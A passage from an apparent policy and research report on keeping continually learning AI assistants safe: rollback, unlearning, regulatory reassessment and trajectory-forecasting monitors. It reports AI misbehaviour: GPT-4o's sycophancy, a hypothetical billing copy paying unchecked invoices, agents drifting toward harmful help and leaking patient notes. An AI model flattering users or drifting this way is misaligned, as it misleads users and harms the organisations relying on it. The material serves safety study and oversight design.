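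According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user proposed, and was widely reported to have supported even delusions and destructive plans. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got it first and paying users followed on Tuesday.

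OpenAI then decided that problems such as deception or an unreliable personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trials with volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, adds that the company was changing how it used feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Without such a change, further training could have made the restored model sycophantic again.

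The restored version hadn't passed a release test for sycophancy either, because OpenAI had no such test. The company preferred it because of how it had behaved with real users. Returning to an audited checkpoint is safe only if the audit covered the fault that prompted the return.

### What the operator needs before it can restore a copy

OpenAI could restore everyone's model from one saved version, but the operator of the 10,000 workplace assistants may need a separate series of saved versions for each copy. If every copy has its own 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, each save takes 200 gigabytes, and a month of daily saves for all the copies takes 60 petabytes. If the copies learn only by writing notes, and each has a megabyte of them, a month of daily saves for all the copies takes 300 gigabytes.

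Saving the weights may not be enough to resume learning exactly as before. Training software also stores running averages of earlier adjustments. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two models with the same weights but different averages may learn differently from then on.

The operator also needs a signal that something is wrong, and that is harder to get from separate copies. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare fault would have appeared many times on the first day. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, an office that has 50 conversations a day with its own copy will see it once in 20 days on average, and whoever sees it may not recognise it. A more sensitive alarm would help, but false alarms also do harm. If 1% of sound copies set off the alarm each week and the operator restores them automatically, about 100 offices a week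 needlessly lose what their assistant has learned.

Next, the operator has to decide how many copies to restore. If one office taught its copy something harmful, restoring only that copy preserves what the other 9,999 have learned. If the fault comes from the original snapshot or a shared memory, the other copies may have it too. If it is in the shared memory, a restored copy could also pick it up again. The operator can pause learning everywhere, test the other copies for the fault, and then decide.

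Users could make some of these decisions. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices, describes software that keeps adapting but lets its user go back to an earlier state or the factory version. A hospital could then act on a local problem without waiting for the manufacturer. This works only for faults that users notice, and a hospital may not notice that its software has begun to miss a few more tumours. The option to go back is useful, but the operator still has to do its own tests.

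Finally, Chen and colleagues say a rollback may have to cover memories and files outside the weights, including summaries, learned skills, permissions, stored plans and shared documents, because any of them can carry a bad lesson back to the copy. They recommend isolating suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

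The server that runs the model also keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, to save time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of models from seven families in which leftovers from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

### A copy that goes wrong on day 12

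Suppose the copy in the hospital's billing office passes an evaluation on day 0. Over the next 12 days, it learns useful things about the office. On day 12, a clerk praises it for paying an urgent invoice without checking that the goods had arrived, and it writes itself a note to pay suppliers immediately. An accountant notices on day 26.

If the operator restores the checkpoint from day 0, the copy loses 26 days of learning. What it learned on 12 of those days was sound, so the clerks will have to teach it again how the office works. The rollback also doesn't reverse the payments the copy made during the other 14 days, when it paid invoices without checking them. At 30 invoices a day, somebody has to review about 420 payments and try to recover the money for goods that never came.

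The operator can save more of the learning if it has other checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Learning lost | Sound learning lost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 26 days | 12 days | Passed the full evaluation |
| Day 7, if there are weekly evaluations | 19 days | 5 days | Passed the full evaluation |
| Morning of day 12, if there are daily saves | 14 days | None | Not yet evaluated |

With daily saves, the operator first has to find out when the fault appeared. It can start by testing the saved state from day 13, halfway between the good state of day 0 and the bad one of day 26. That state fails, so the fault appeared by day 13. The states from days 6, 9, 11 and 12 all pass, so after five tests the operator knows that the fault appeared between the day 12 and day 13 saves. It should still run the full evaluation before redeploying the day 12 state, because the five tests covered only one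 fault.

This search works if the fault appeared once and then stayed. Chen and colleagues warn that a harmful memory can have no effect until a later task retrieves it. The state from day 12 might therefore pass the test and still contain the cause of the fault.

Weekly evaluations can also leave an operator with audited checkpoints that are faulty. Evaluators would have tested the copy again on days 14 and 21, after it went wrong. If they missed the fault, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, the two most recent audited checkpoints would both contain it. An operator who automatically restored the latest one would get a copy that was certified but still had the fault.

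With more frequent checkpoints, a rollback loses less learning, but the 14 days of bad payments are no shorter. Only noticing the fault sooner, or limiting what the copy can do in the meantime, would reduce the harm from those payments. Unlike an aircraft's backup controller, which takes over before a crash, rollback usually comes after some of the harm is done.

Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the rarest. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when their outside actions were held in a buffer for approval. The billing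 office could hold each payment for a day, but this would help only if someone checked the delivery during that time.

### Deleting the note instead

Since the billing copy learned from a note, the operator could delete the note and keep everything else, including what the copy learned in the 12 sound days and whatever it learned correctly afterwards. Deleting the note is probably also safer than keeping it with a warning. Shao and colleagues found that warnings only partly reduced their agent's risky behaviour, whereas the agent showed almost none when it had no memory.

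Finding everything that came from the note is difficult. By day 26, the copy may have put the lesson into a monthly summary or a standard procedure for paying suppliers. According to *Always-On Agents*, deletion in current systems usually removes one version of a memory and leaves the versions derived from it in place.

Chen and colleagues want operators to record which stores they checked and which they couldn't reach, and then to test whether the original problem comes back. For the billing copy, the operator would make a duplicate, delete the note and everything known to derive from it, and give the duplicate invoices for goods that haven't arrived. If the duplicate still pays them, the operator has missed something, or the copy has learned the same behavior from another source.

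Deleting notes is better when the operator can trace the fault to a few of them. If the operator can't explain the fault, a full rollback is safer because it removes causes that nobody has identified.

### Removing a lesson from the weights

If the copy had learned by changing its weights, there would be no note to delete. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data while keeping the model's other abilities. Some train the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, and others interfere with how it represents the subject internally.

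Unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the rest. If the model can answer, it had kept those facts, since the retraining didn't include them. The paper cites a 2024 study in which recovery rates exceeded 88%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) therefore classes most gradient-based methods as suppression, meaning the model stops giving an answer under ordinary conditions but may still know it.

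Further training on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning, so a copy that keeps learning might recover a bad lesson through its ordinary work.

Newer unlearning methods make relearning somewhat harder. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested one on a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented authors. The model resisted relearning those facts better than it did after earlier methods, but not as well as a model retrained without them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that resistance depends on which weights a method changes, and that the overall size of the change is a poor guide. This is a reason to be careful with Barez's idea of keeping each copy within a set distance of its evaluated state, at least if that distance is only the total change in its weights.

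Abdullah X describes an exact alternative. During training, the software records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To remove an example later, the software loads a checkpoint from before the model saw that example and repeats the rest of training with a blank in its place. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples. Every weight matched the corresponding weight in a separate reference run that had ignored the same examples.

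The operator must have kept the records from the start, and how much training it has to repeat depends on when the unwanted examples appeared. If the billing copy learned the lesson from one example on day 12, the operator has to repeat 14 of the 26 days of training. If the copy learned it from 20 examples scattered at random over the 26 days, the earliest will on average fall just after day 1, so the operator has to repeat nearly all of the training.

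Replay can also reteach a copy the behavior the operator wanted to undo, because the copy's actions shape its later training data. After day 12, the copy paid suppliers without checking, and clerks thanked it for being quick. Replaying those exchanges could teach it to skip the checks again. The operator would have to remove them too, and if it can't tell which exchanges could have this effect, it may have to discard all 14 days.

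### Refresher training

A developer could regularly reinforce good behaviour instead of removing a bad lesson. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a model that learns during use might get a little character training, which reinforces its intended values and personality, before it returns to service each day. The post compares this to the frequent Composer updates that Jackson and colleagues describe, although the cycle they describe includes no such training.

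There is some evidence that mixing in safety examples from earlier training could help a model keep refusing harmful requests as it learns. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry material. The success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier training, the rate was again about 2%.

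That is a large benefit for little extra training. Shao and colleagues had much less success when they gave a model a short course of safety training after it had drifted. The two experiments differ too much to prove that timing is the reason, but they suggest mixing in safety examples while a copy learns rather than waiting until it has drifted.

A refresher is likely to protect only the behaviour its examples cover. Examples of refusing to help with crimes probably won't teach the billing copy to check deliveries. The training also produces new weights, so somebody still has to test them. Regular refreshers would be useful for copies that learn through their weights, but they wouldn't replace the ability to restore those copies to an audited checkpoint.

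### Keeping the learning in-house

A developer can avoid most of these problems by limiting how much released copies can learn. It would keep the learning system inside the company and, from time to time, evaluate a snapshot and release it with its weights fixed.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that the company would release such snapshots about as fast as it could test them thoroughly, with each one replacing the last. Only highly trusted partners working on difficult research would have access to the learning system itself. All 10,000 employers would then use the same model, and the operator could reverse a bad release, as OpenAI did.

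The employers would lose some of the benefit, because a central snapshot can't learn every office's habits. They could keep local notes and carry them over to each new snapshot, but evaluators would have tested the snapshot without them. The learning system could also cause harm inside the company, where it may have access to valuable code and computers. GPT-4o's April update was also a snapshot that OpenAI had evaluated and released, so this arrangement makes faults easier to reverse but doesn't prevent them.

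*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way to let a model learn after release without giving up the tested file. The paper argues that the main drawback of learning in use is the loss of certification, because test reports and approvals refer to one set of stored numbers. Its method keeps changes to the weights within limits that leave the released file the same, so the operator can always return to the tested version. But the old test results don't automatically apply to the model while it uses what it has learned.

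### What the restored copy does next

Rollback resets the copy's state *z* to a known starting point, *z*₀, provided that the operator restores everything that affects the copy's behaviour. It doesn't change the update rule *U* or the workplace that supplies the inputs and feedback, so it guarantees nothing about what the copy becomes next.

The billing clerks still want suppliers paid quickly. If they praise the restored copy for the same shortcut, it could be paying invoices without checking them again 12 days later. It might also behave differently, since chance affects its answers and the clerks may have become more careful. The operator is more likely to prevent a repeat if it removes the cause, as Cursor did when it changed Composer's rewards. In this case, the operator could make the payment program reject any invoice without a delivery record.

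The restored copy could also keep a record of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026), which is meant for long tasks that fail partway through, returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps information from the previous attempt so that the agent can try something else. An operator could adapt this method by restoring the billing copy to day 0 and adding a note about the unchecked payments. The copy would then differ from the system that passed the evaluation, so the operator should test it with the note in place.

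After the rollback, the usual testing schedule may be too slow, because a copy that has already gone wrong once in this office is a higher risk than a randomly chosen one. The operator could give a duplicate of the copy a few invoices without delivery records every day for the first month. If the results reliably predicted that the copy would pay such invoices, the operator could roll it back again before it did.

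## When AI laws and company policies require a new assessment

So far the operator has decided for itself when to test a copy or restore an earlier version, but laws and developers' own safety policies can also require a new assessment. Most of them require one when somebody releases a new model or deliberately changes an old one, but the 10,000 assistants can change a great deal without either happening.

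### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The strictest requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including many used to recruit staff, mark students' work or diagnose patients. Before a provider (usually the developer) puts such a system on the market, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

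Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3* defines a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

*Article 43* makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must have assessed them at the start.

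Suppose the developer sells the assistant to schools for marking essays, which makes it a high-risk system. The documentation states that each copy will adapt to its school's marking style, and that at least 90% of its marks will be within one grade of the teachers' marks. One copy adapts and reaches 93%, so it needs no new assessment. Another falls to 84%. The developer planned for adaptation but not for this result, so the exception no longer applies, and the developer has to assess the system again if the fall affects compliance.

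*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, also reads the exception as requiring learned changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It points out that providers can choose how broadly to define those limits. A developer might write only that copies "will adapt to feedback", which describes almost any change. The FDA has to authorise a change control plan before a manufacturer can use it, but for most high-risk uses under the AI Act, including education and recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve a vague plan before release.

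Even a precise plan for changing one system can overlook the effects on another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, because its developers tested it with the old estimates. The same could happen with assistants that pass work to one another.

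The developer also has to find out that a copy has fallen to 84%. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but a developer that looks only at the average over all schools might not notice one bad copy. It is unclear whether that copy alone would count as a new system or whether the developer would have to reassess the whole product. The school might even become responsible, though its teachers had only corrected some marks, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

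### When a copy learns a high-risk job

Most of the 10,000 assistants would not be high-risk, because the developer sells them for general office work. An employer that gives its copy a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. CERRE finds it hard to decide when an employer has done this. For example, staff in a personnel department might use a general assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' skills, while still ranking the candidates themselves.

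A copy that learns can make the change even more gradual. The primary school's copy might start by writing letters to parents. Teachers then ask it to comment on a few essays, it remembers what they liked, and a year later it suggests most of the marks, though nobody decided to install a marking system. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and documentation, which all still describe an office assistant. CERRE doubts that the rule suits agents that move into high-risk work by themselves, and notes that a general-purpose system usually has no original conformity assessment to compare them with.

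### Feedback loops

Article 15 has a separate requirement for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must develop them in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

For example, the marking copy might give slightly low marks to pupils who write in a regional dialect. Teachers correct the obvious mistakes and accept the rest. If the copy learns from every accepted mark, it learns from its own low marks as if they were the school's own, and next term it may mark these pupils even lower. The developer could weaken this feedback loop by letting the copy learn only from essays that teachers marked before seeing its suggested mark.

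This is one of the few legal requirements aimed directly at what happens when an AI system learns in use. But it governs how the provider designs the system and doesn't set a date for retesting it. It may also be too narrow to cover the copy at the security firm. That copy's obliging answers attract more requests of the same kind, but they aren't necessarily biased in the usual sense.

Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life and its instructions to declare its level of accuracy. Once the copies diverge, a single declared figure can't be right for every school. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions. A guideline from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on systems that continue to learn, including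 how their accuracy can degrade and what providers can do about it.

### The new dates and the systems they leave out

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, so the exception for planned learning, in the fourth, remains. The delay gives time to finish the technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

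The amendment also confirms a grace period that could matter a great deal for copies that learn. A provider that lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030.

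The 10,000 assistants might keep the same design, including the same method of learning, while their behaviour diverges. On a literal reading, a private school could use a marking assistant released in November 2027 for years without any conformity assessment. A regulator could argue that new weights amount to a new design, but that argument would be harder for a copy that had learned only by writing notes.

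### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle, but covers only models, "not AI systems".

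A provider that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the same process applies before a significant update. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the provider must repeat the assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if the way systems use the model has changed substantially. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter evaluations at points it chooses in advance, which may depend on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or who has access.

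These rules are better suited to models that keep learning than rules that apply only to releases. Providers must monitor models in use and leave a safety margin for abilities that emerge after the assessment. They also may not train a model on outside evaluators' questions and answers without consent, which partly addresses Barez and Chan's warning about systems that learn from their tests.

The provider records its assessment in a model report for the EU's AI Office. It must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a change in what the model can do or tends to do. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

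A model counts as similarly safe if the provider can compare it with a reference model whose risks the provider has already found acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The provider then has less to report and doesn't need an independent outside evaluation.

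This is sensible for a smaller version of a tested model, but it would be risky for copies that have learned. The security firm's copy might be no more capable than the snapshot but refuse far less often. The provider would have to take that into account if it knew, but it won't know unless someone measures the difference. If copies learn only by writing notes, the provider could also argue that the model hasn't changed, even though the assistants built on it have.

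### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain in it how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

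That last requirement lets the company define what counts as a substantial modification. A developer could include any measured fall in refusals among deployed copies, or it could count only the versions that it releases itself. Under the second definition, it would not have to publish a new transparency report for the 10,000 assistants, however much they learned.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's wording on new and modified models. The two laws differ more on how quickly developers must report a critical safety incident, with a deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports can reveal a problem in a single deployed copy, but only a very serious one, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. Developers wouldn't have to report a copy that had learned to pay invoices without checking them.

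Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, even in years without a release. But these audits examine the developer, and an auditor checking whether the company has followed its published framework will learn about diverging copies only if the framework requires the company to look for them.

### What counts as change in company policies

The leading developers' safety policies have used several measures of change. These policies are revised often, so it matters which version one reads.

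Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

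A compute threshold would miss almost everything that workplace copies learn, though it makes sense for a developer training ever larger models. If the original model has 100 billion weights and took 10²⁶ operations to train, and each copy trains on 10 million tokens a year, one copy uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. All 10,000 together use 6 × 10²², or 0.06% of the original training. Copies that learn by writing notes use no training compute. Commission guidelines from July 2025 also set an indicative compute threshold for when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. That threshold is a third of the original training compute, so every employer in the example would be far below it.

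Later policies rely more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. Examples include small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and new conditions of use that make an earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires an assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.

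In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to center on risk reports, which it is to publish every three to six months. Of the three companies' policies, this one is the most likely to lead to a new document about a product that has had no new release. The table shows how each rule would apply if the developer released only one version of the assistant.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | What the rule covers | Result for the 10,000 copies |
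|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if high-risk | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A system | None, if the documentation covers what they learn |
| EU code of practice | A material change in the risk or in how the model is used; also six months for the most capable models | A model, including its use in systems | An update, if the developer accepts that the model or its use has changed |
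| California and New York | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | A model or version | None, apart from reports of serious incidents |
| Illinois, from 2028 | A year passing | A developer | A yearly audit, which may not test any copy |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Three to six months passing | The company's models | A new risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment that may be more dangerous | A deployment | None, unless the company treats learning as an update |
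| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities | A model or version | None, unless a copy counts as a version |

No rule in the table clearly requires anyone to test a deployed copy because of what it has learned. Several would apply if the developer already knew about the change, so a developer that doesn't check for changes has less to report. The experiments on agents also repeatedly found that agents became more willing to help with harmful requests. The measures of capability miss this fault because a copy can develop it without becoming more capable.

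### More checks before release, or checks throughout

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers of the most advanced AI from deploying it unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Before release, evaluators have only one system to examine and the developer can still withhold it, whereas a released system may have 10,000 copies in 10,000 offices, and some harms can't be undone. With a pre-deployment check, a company also knows what it must do before it can start selling, while a duty to reassess could interrupt its customers' work at any time.

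Repeated assessment also costs money. When an early draft of the EU code included reviews of safety frameworks every six months, industry objected that the reviews would take engineers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. The final code sets a minimum of one review a year. The objection is reasonable for a frozen model, since a second review may add little, but it is much weaker for copies that have been learning for six months.

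CERRE and Barez are among those who support assessing a system throughout its life. CERRE argues that enforcement of the AI Act has to account for frequent changes after release, and Barez wants further learning to trigger new evaluations. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for developers that includes sections on monitoring after release and updating model reports. The experiments on agents support continued assessment, because a test of an agent's original state could not have measured how its safety changed as it learned from ordinary tasks.

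A fixed schedule wouldn't be enough by itself. The customer-service agent learned to grant unreasonable refunds within ten rounds of passing a test. A busy copy might get through ten conversations in a morning, so a report every six months would come far too late. To prevent harm that quick, the developer would need to set limits before release on what a copy can do.

The stronger argument for regular reports is that they make the developer check the copies. Regulators could make the reports more useful, without requiring 10,000 full evaluations, by having the developer state how many randomly chosen copies it tested, how their results compared with the snapshot's, and which kinds of workplace it left out. The regulator could then estimate how many unsafe copies might remain, and would notice if the developer had retested only the original snapshot.

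## Testing how a system learns: trajectory evaluation

A test of a deployed copy shows only how the copy behaves on that day. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how a system changes as it learns, starting before release. A copy's "trajectory" is their term for the path its behaviour takes. If evaluators knew which trajectories were likely, they could use one evaluation to learn something about thousands of copies that nobody had examined.

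### Mapping and forecasting

A copy's full state, including all its notes and weights, is too large to compare directly with another system's. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile, which covers what the copy can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A trajectory is a series of these profiles.

Under their proposal, evaluators would map the profiles that a system can reach, how likely each one is under ordinary use, and how easily an attacker could bring it about. This map would help a developer decide whether to release the system. Evaluators would also forecast how a particular copy's profile will change with the experiences it is about to have, to help an operator decide which copies to pause.

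To draw the map, evaluators need a sandbox, a closed environment in which many copies work through long simulated histories in parallel. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, have other models play users who react to what the copy does, or let the copy choose its next task. Users who react are important because a copy's behaviour affects what people later ask of it. At intervals, evaluators pause learning and run ordinary tests to record each copy's current profile.

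To make the forecasts, evaluators would train a predictive monitor on these histories. The monitor would use a copy's present state and upcoming inputs to predict the resulting profile. It should also estimate its own uncertainty and warn the operator when a copy becomes harder to predict or somebody seems to be steering it.

### 200 simulated careers

Suppose the developer of the workplace assistant simulates 200 careers before release. Each career starts from the same snapshot and covers six months in an invented office, with a safety test at the end of every month. That makes 1,200 tests. Testing 10,000 real copies every month for the same period would take 60,000 tests, though it wouldn't require simulating the work.

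All 200 copies pass at first. One fails in the third month, and by the end of the sixth month four have failed, all in offices where the staff praised speed. The estimated share of unsafe copies after six months is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%, or 50 to 500 of the 10,000 real copies. The praise may have contributed to the failures, so the developer can change how the assistant responds to it and run the simulation again before any real office has the problem.

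The estimate depends on how closely the simulated offices resemble the real ones. If 20 of the 200 simulated offices rewarded speed, the failure rate in those offices was 4 in 20. If half of the real offices reward speed, the same rate would produce 1,000 unsafe copies, twice the top of the range. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which careers were sampled, but not for mistakes in designing them. The simulation also can't identify which real copies will go wrong, and it measures nothing after the sixth month.

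If all 200 careers had ended safely, the upper bound would have been about 1.5%, or 150 copies, under the same assumption about the offices.

### An experiment with office assistants

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave AI office assistants long streams of work, including about 4,000 invented interactions each at a medical practice and a university registrar's office. After every 200 interactions, they saved the assistant's memory and ran the same 40 test requests with it, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They also ran each request with no memory, and counted a failure only if the assistant was unsafe with its memory but safe without it.

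A typical failure involves two patients with diabetes. The assistant has stored notes about the first patient's treatment. When the second patient asks about medication, the assistant finds those notes and includes them in its reply. Nobody attacked the system, and storage and search both worked as designed.

Failures generally became more frequent as the memory grew. The failure rate reached about 30% to 50% with designs that search broadly through all stored material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% with one that favours recent material. These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers picked requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. The trend was the same for randomly chosen requests, but the rates were lower.

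The experiment also shows why the test requests have to stay the same. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted failures on real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the count rose with and without memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

### How good forecasts are so far

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that uses what an assistant has retrieved from memory to predict, before the assistant answers, whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of the failures at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. Its other scores imply that roughly half its warnings were false alarms. An operator could tolerate that if a warning only made the assistant answer without the retrieved memory.

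This monitor predicts only one answer ahead, but an operator would like predictions months ahead. The 200 careers provide little data for training a monitor to do that, because they contain only four failures. The developer could simulate harsher offices to produce more failures, but would then have to exclude those careers when estimating the fleet's failure rate.

Even a mediocre long-range monitor would be useful for choosing which copies to test. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 copies will become unsafe, and the monitor flags 90% of them along with 5% of the others. It flags 180 copies that will become unsafe and 490 that will not. The operator can then run the full test on 670 copies instead of 10,000, but will miss 20 of the unsafe ones.

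Nobody has shown that a monitor can do this well over months, but a related benchmark gives some idea of the difficulty. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters could predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Their best forecaster had an AI model read the data and rate how strongly it encouraged bad behaviour, then combined the ratings with past results from weaker models. Given one case in which the fault appeared and one in which it didn't, this forecaster ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Leading models that only read a sample of the data and guessed were right 48% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance.

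That task is easier than forecasting how a deployed copy will change, because the forecaster can inspect the training data in advance. An operator doesn't know what requests a deployed copy will learn from, such as those a billing office will send its assistant months later.

### Small differences that grow

Forecasting may also have a limit that better monitors can't remove. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor relies on similar copies having similar futures. This fails in a chaotic system, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists, for example, understand the equations for weather well, but they can't measure the atmosphere precisely enough to forecast a particular day months ahead.

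Suppose two copies of an AI handle billing in identical offices. A clerk thanks both for paying an invoice quickly, but one copy gets the message just before it writes its weekly summary and the other just after, so only the first copy's summary mentions speed. That copy then pays a little faster, receives more thanks and writes more about speed, and by summer the two copies treat suppliers quite differently. A monitor that checked both copies on the morning of the message would have found almost no difference between them.

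The growth rate determines how far ahead anyone can predict. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a difference of size *δ* reaches size 1 after about

ln(1/*δ*) / *Λ* steps

where *Λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast differences grow. If differences double every week, a difference of one thousandth takes ten weeks to reach size 1. Measuring the copy a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten more weeks.

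Nobody knows whether this happens to assistants that learn. The same paper notes that nobody has measured this exponent for language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found something similar within single answers. When the researchers made a tiny change inside a model, the difference stayed hidden as long as the model produced the same words. Once it produced a different word, the two lines of reasoning separated quickly.

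Chaos would interfere less with estimates across many copies than with predictions about a single copy. Climate scientists can describe a typical July without knowing the weather on any particular day, and an evaluator might similarly learn what share of copies go wrong without knowing which. The office experiment offers some support for this. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the interactions, failures in several memory designs still rose as more was stored, so the overall trend didn't depend on the exact order. One design, which organises memories as a tree, had far fewer failures after full shuffling, so order does matter for some systems.

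A developer could check for sensitivity directly by running some of the 200 careers twice, changing one sentence in the copy's notes for the second run, and measuring how fast the two versions diverge.

### Patterns that no simulated history reaches

The map has a different weakness. A learning system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors. Once a copy comes near one, further experience tends to pull it in and keep it there.

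Suppose the primary school's copy can settle into either of two habits, each of which reinforces itself. It learns to ask before marking if teachers correct the marks it suggests, but if they accept everything, it learns to mark alone, and the teachers then check even less. If every simulated teacher is conscientious, all the simulated school careers end in the first habit, and the results contain no sign of the second.

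In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. The conversations started out alike but drifted into a style typical of each model, and repeated runs ended similarly. When two different models debated, each could shift the other away from its usual style. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A sandbox in which copies talked only to one another would have missed these shifts. However, the debates lasted only 20 turns, and the researchers studied style and opinions, not safety.

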